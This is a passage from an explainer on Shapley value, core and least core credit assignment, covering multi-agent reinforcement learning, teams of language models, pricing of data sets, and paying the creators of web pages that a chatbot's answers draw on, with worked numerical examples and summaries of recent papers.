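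In *SHAQ*, agents that all choose their best actions also receive equal credit, whatever their roles. Equal credit is not always stable, even in a convex game. In the students' game 2, it would give 25 to player 1, who adds nothing, and players 2, 3 and 4 would get 75 together when they could earn 100 without player 1.

The method can work anyway, because these agents cannot leave the team. Training needs credit that reflects useful behaviour. Two predators that captured an animal received 4.29 and 4.06, two that stood next to one without capturing it received 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far away received 2.47 and 2.84. In the main comparison, the method beat every rival on five of the six harder maps of the video game StarCraft, and only one rival did better on the sixth.

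Later papers make different assumptions. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) assumes a convex game, so the theorem applies if that assumption holds. *Shapley Machine* (2025) assumes superadditivity and argues that this loses no generality, because one can replace any game with its superadditive cover. In the cover, a coalition's worth is the most its members could earn by staying together or dividing into separate groups. The cover is superadditive but need not be convex. For example, the workshop game at t = 34 is its own cover, so the replacement leaves it nonconvex.

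*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the nucleolus instead, which is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, so the game does not need to be convex. The paper assumes that this property also holds in games that unfold over time. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value but trains agents to satisfy its axioms directly. This avoids estimating the worths of many coalitions, a step that can make learning unstable.

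How much stability matters depends on who controls the agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) links the Shapley value to what each agent contributed and the core to what each could insist on. If one designer decides which agents are on the team, none of them can insist on anything. Agents with different owners may be able to insist on a share, since an owner can withdraw an agent that earns too little.

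### Credit within teams of language models

Language models increasingly work in teams, such as one model planning a task and others carrying it out. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains such teams with credit based on the Shapley value, but approximates it to save computation. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score after removing that worker's part. This marginal contribution to all the others is only one of the terms that the Shapley value averages.

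Suppose a task worth 1 needs a writer and at least one of two checkers, as in the glove market with one left glove. If each agent is credited with the value lost by removing it, the writer gets 1 and each checker gets 0, which is also the only split in the core. The Shapley value gives the writer 2/3 and each checker 1/6. For training, the Shapley value looks better here, because credit of 0 does nothing to reinforce checking, and the team would fail if both checkers stopped. If the task needed both checkers, removing any of the three would lose everything, so the removal credits would add up to 3 instead of 1.

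*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide a team's score and turns the shares into training signals. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's Shapley value before contacting it, to decide whether to call it. The value of a coalition in this game is the quality of its result minus the cost of running its agents. Subtracting a fixed cost for each agent doesn't affect convexity, just as private incomes didn't affect it in the workshop example.

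An average over all coalitions could be misleading for this purpose, since a second checker has a positive Shapley value but adds nothing once the first is working. The proposed predictor can account for this because its inputs include the agents already on the team. After each task, the system would compute the actual Shapley values, or estimate them from random orders for larger teams, and use them to improve the predictor.

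Stability matters more when agents pursue their own rewards. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language models negotiate and then redistribute their rewards according to the Shapley value. The paper's worked example has two agents, who end up with equal shares. Every superadditive game with two players is convex, so the Shapley split is stable whenever the two agents earn at least as much together as they would separately. With three agents, a superadditive game need not be convex, and the Shapley split may be unstable.

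### Paying for data

Machine learning researchers also use the Shapley value to determine what data are worth. The players are either data set owners or individual data points, and a coalition's worth is how much its data improve a model. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi, 2020) describes both methods that use these values to detect corrupted data and a proposed marketplace that uses them to divide revenue among sellers.

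Data sets often overlap, so each one adds less when combined with others. Suppose three owners' data sets each raise a model's accuracy by 20 points on their own. Owners 1 and 2 have the same records, so their combined data also raises it by 20. Owner 3's records are partly different, and combining them with those of either or both of the others raises accuracy by 30. An owner's contribution never grows as the coalition grows, and sometimes shrinks, so the core is empty. If buyers paid one unit per point, the owners would earn 60 in total by selling to separate buyers but only 30 by pooling their data.

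The Shapley value gives the three owners 8.33, 8.33 and 13.33. The least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, gives each of them 10. Each owner is then 10 short of the 20 they could earn alone, while under the Shapley value owners 1 and 2 would each be 11.67 short. But the least core does not reward owner 3 for having the only unique records.

According to *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia argued in their 2021 paper "If you like Shapley then you'll love the core" that the core is a better basis than the Shapley value for valuing data. They also showed how to approximate the least core by sampling coalitions. The core makes most sense when the players are owners, who may refuse to take part if they are underpaid, rather than single data points, which can't leave.

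A defender of Shapley's axioms can reply that the least core is not additive. In the example, suppose 10 points come from questions that only the records of owners 1 and 2 can answer, 10 from questions that anyone's records can answer, and 10 from questions that only owner 3's records can answer. If the owners divide the proceeds separately for each type of question, the least core gives the following payoffs.

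| Questions | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only records of owners 1 and 2 help | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Anyone's records help | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Only owner 3's records help | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 |

If the owners divide everything at once, each gets 10. Owner 3 would therefore prefer separate accounts, and the other two would prefer a single one. The Shapley value gives the same payoffs either way, which is an advantage for a model that answers many kinds of question for many customers.

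Data can also be complementary. A person's height and weight may each be of little use for judging their health but very useful together. Tripathi and colleagues treat such measurements, called features, as the players, and define a coalition's worth as how much it reduces a classifier's error. They examine the convex cases separately because the Shapley value is in the core in those cases.

### Credit for the sources of an AI answer

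When a chatbot searches the web, its answer draws on pages that other people wrote. In *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Harris, Prasad and Trockman treat the creators of these pages as players who share the value of the answer, which is set at 1. A coalition's worth is the value of the answer the model would have written from that coalition's pages alone. The platform can't observe these worths and has to estimate them, for example by having a language model grade the alternative answers. The approach also covers videos that use the likenesses of several people.

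In the simplest case, a coalition's worth is 1 if its pages are enough to answer the question and 0 otherwise. As in Abe's test, the core is non-empty only if some creator is indispensable (has a veto). If two pages each contain the full answer, the core is empty, and the least core gives each creator 1/2.

Convexity is stricter still. It requires exactly one minimal set of pages, meaning a set that is enough but would not be if any page were removed. Two different minimal sets would be worth 2 in total, but their union is worth 1 and the pages they share are worth 0, which violates convexity. The glove market has the same form, and it is not convex because it has two minimal sets, even though the owner of the left glove has a veto.

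These conclusions depend on leaving the platform out of the game. The creators of the pages could not write the answer without a language model, so if the platform were a player, it would have a veto over every answer, and the core would never be empty. If two pages both contained the answer, the platform would be like the owner of the only left glove, and the core would give it the whole reward. Paying creators according to what the model could do with their pages is therefore a choice in their favour, whatever their bargaining power.

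Errors in the estimated worths can matter even when they affect a small share of coalitions. In an example from the paper, only coalitions that contain all of group A can answer a question, but the estimate also gives a worth of 1 to coalitions that contain all of group B. (The paper prints "and" where it should print "or".) With 32 creators in two equal groups, the estimate is wrong for only about one coalition in 65,000. The true game has a non-empty core, but in the estimated game every split leaves some coalition short by at least 1/2.

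The paper therefore bounds the difference between the true and estimated least core values using lotteries that draw a coalition at random and give every creator the same chance of being in it. The difference is at most the largest average error under any such lottery. In the example, the lottery with the largest average error picks all of group B and all but one member of group A with probability 16/17, and group A alone otherwise. The estimate is wrong for every coalition of the first kind, so the average error is 16/17, while the actual difference is 1/2. If no estimated worth is wrong by more than δ, a split from the estimated least core leaves no coalition short by more than the true least core value plus 2δ.

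A marginal vector calculated from estimated worths is approximately stable if either the estimated or the true worths are convex. If the estimated worths are convex, no coalition's total reward falls short of its true worth by more than the largest single error, however many creators there are. If only the true worths are convex, the errors accumulate over the coalitions formed as creators join in the order used to calculate the vector. With 32 creators and errors of 0.01 in each of these estimates, the shortfall is guaranteed only to be at most 0.62.

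The experiments don't assume convexity. They use 32 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, and 32 more generated with a language model. Each question comes with 32 documents, some containing the full answer, some only part of it and some nothing useful. Finding a coalition's worth took two calls to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one to answer the question from the coalition's documents and one to grade the answer.

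Yan and Procaccia's sampling method checked 4,096 coalitions per question, which took 8,192 calls. The new method works like Lee and colleagues' search for pooled budgets, repeatedly adding coalitions that receive too little to a short list. When it searched at random, it needed a median of about 2,200 calls on BrowseComp-Plus and reached the same shortfall as the sampling method, 0.64. When a language model suggested which coalitions might be receiving too little, the median fell to between 64 and 145 calls across BrowseComp-Plus and the generated questions, with shortfalls between 0.51 and 0.80. Asking the model for a fair split in a single call gave shortfalls that were on average within about 20% of the sampling method's on BrowseComp-Plus and 10% on the generated questions.

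These shortfalls are the 99th percentile over 4,096 other coalitions, so a shortfall of 0.64 means that about one coalition in a hundred could answer the question alone but would receive at most 36% of the value. Splits designed to be as stable as possible were therefore still far from stable, probably because any one of several documents or sets of documents was often enough to answer the question.

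The faster searches also divided the credit differently. Sampling gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents and missed 3.6% of the documents labelled as containing the full answer. The searches guided by a language model gave credit to at most 2% of the irrelevant documents, but some versions missed up to 47% of those with the full answer.

The labels were imperfect, since only 64% of the BrowseComp-Plus documents labelled as containing the answer led the model to it when it saw them alone. The worths were also imperfect, because the model could often use what it had learned in training to guess an answer from partial information. Harris, Prasad and Trockman suggest that creators might then be paid only for what their pages add to the model's own knowledge.
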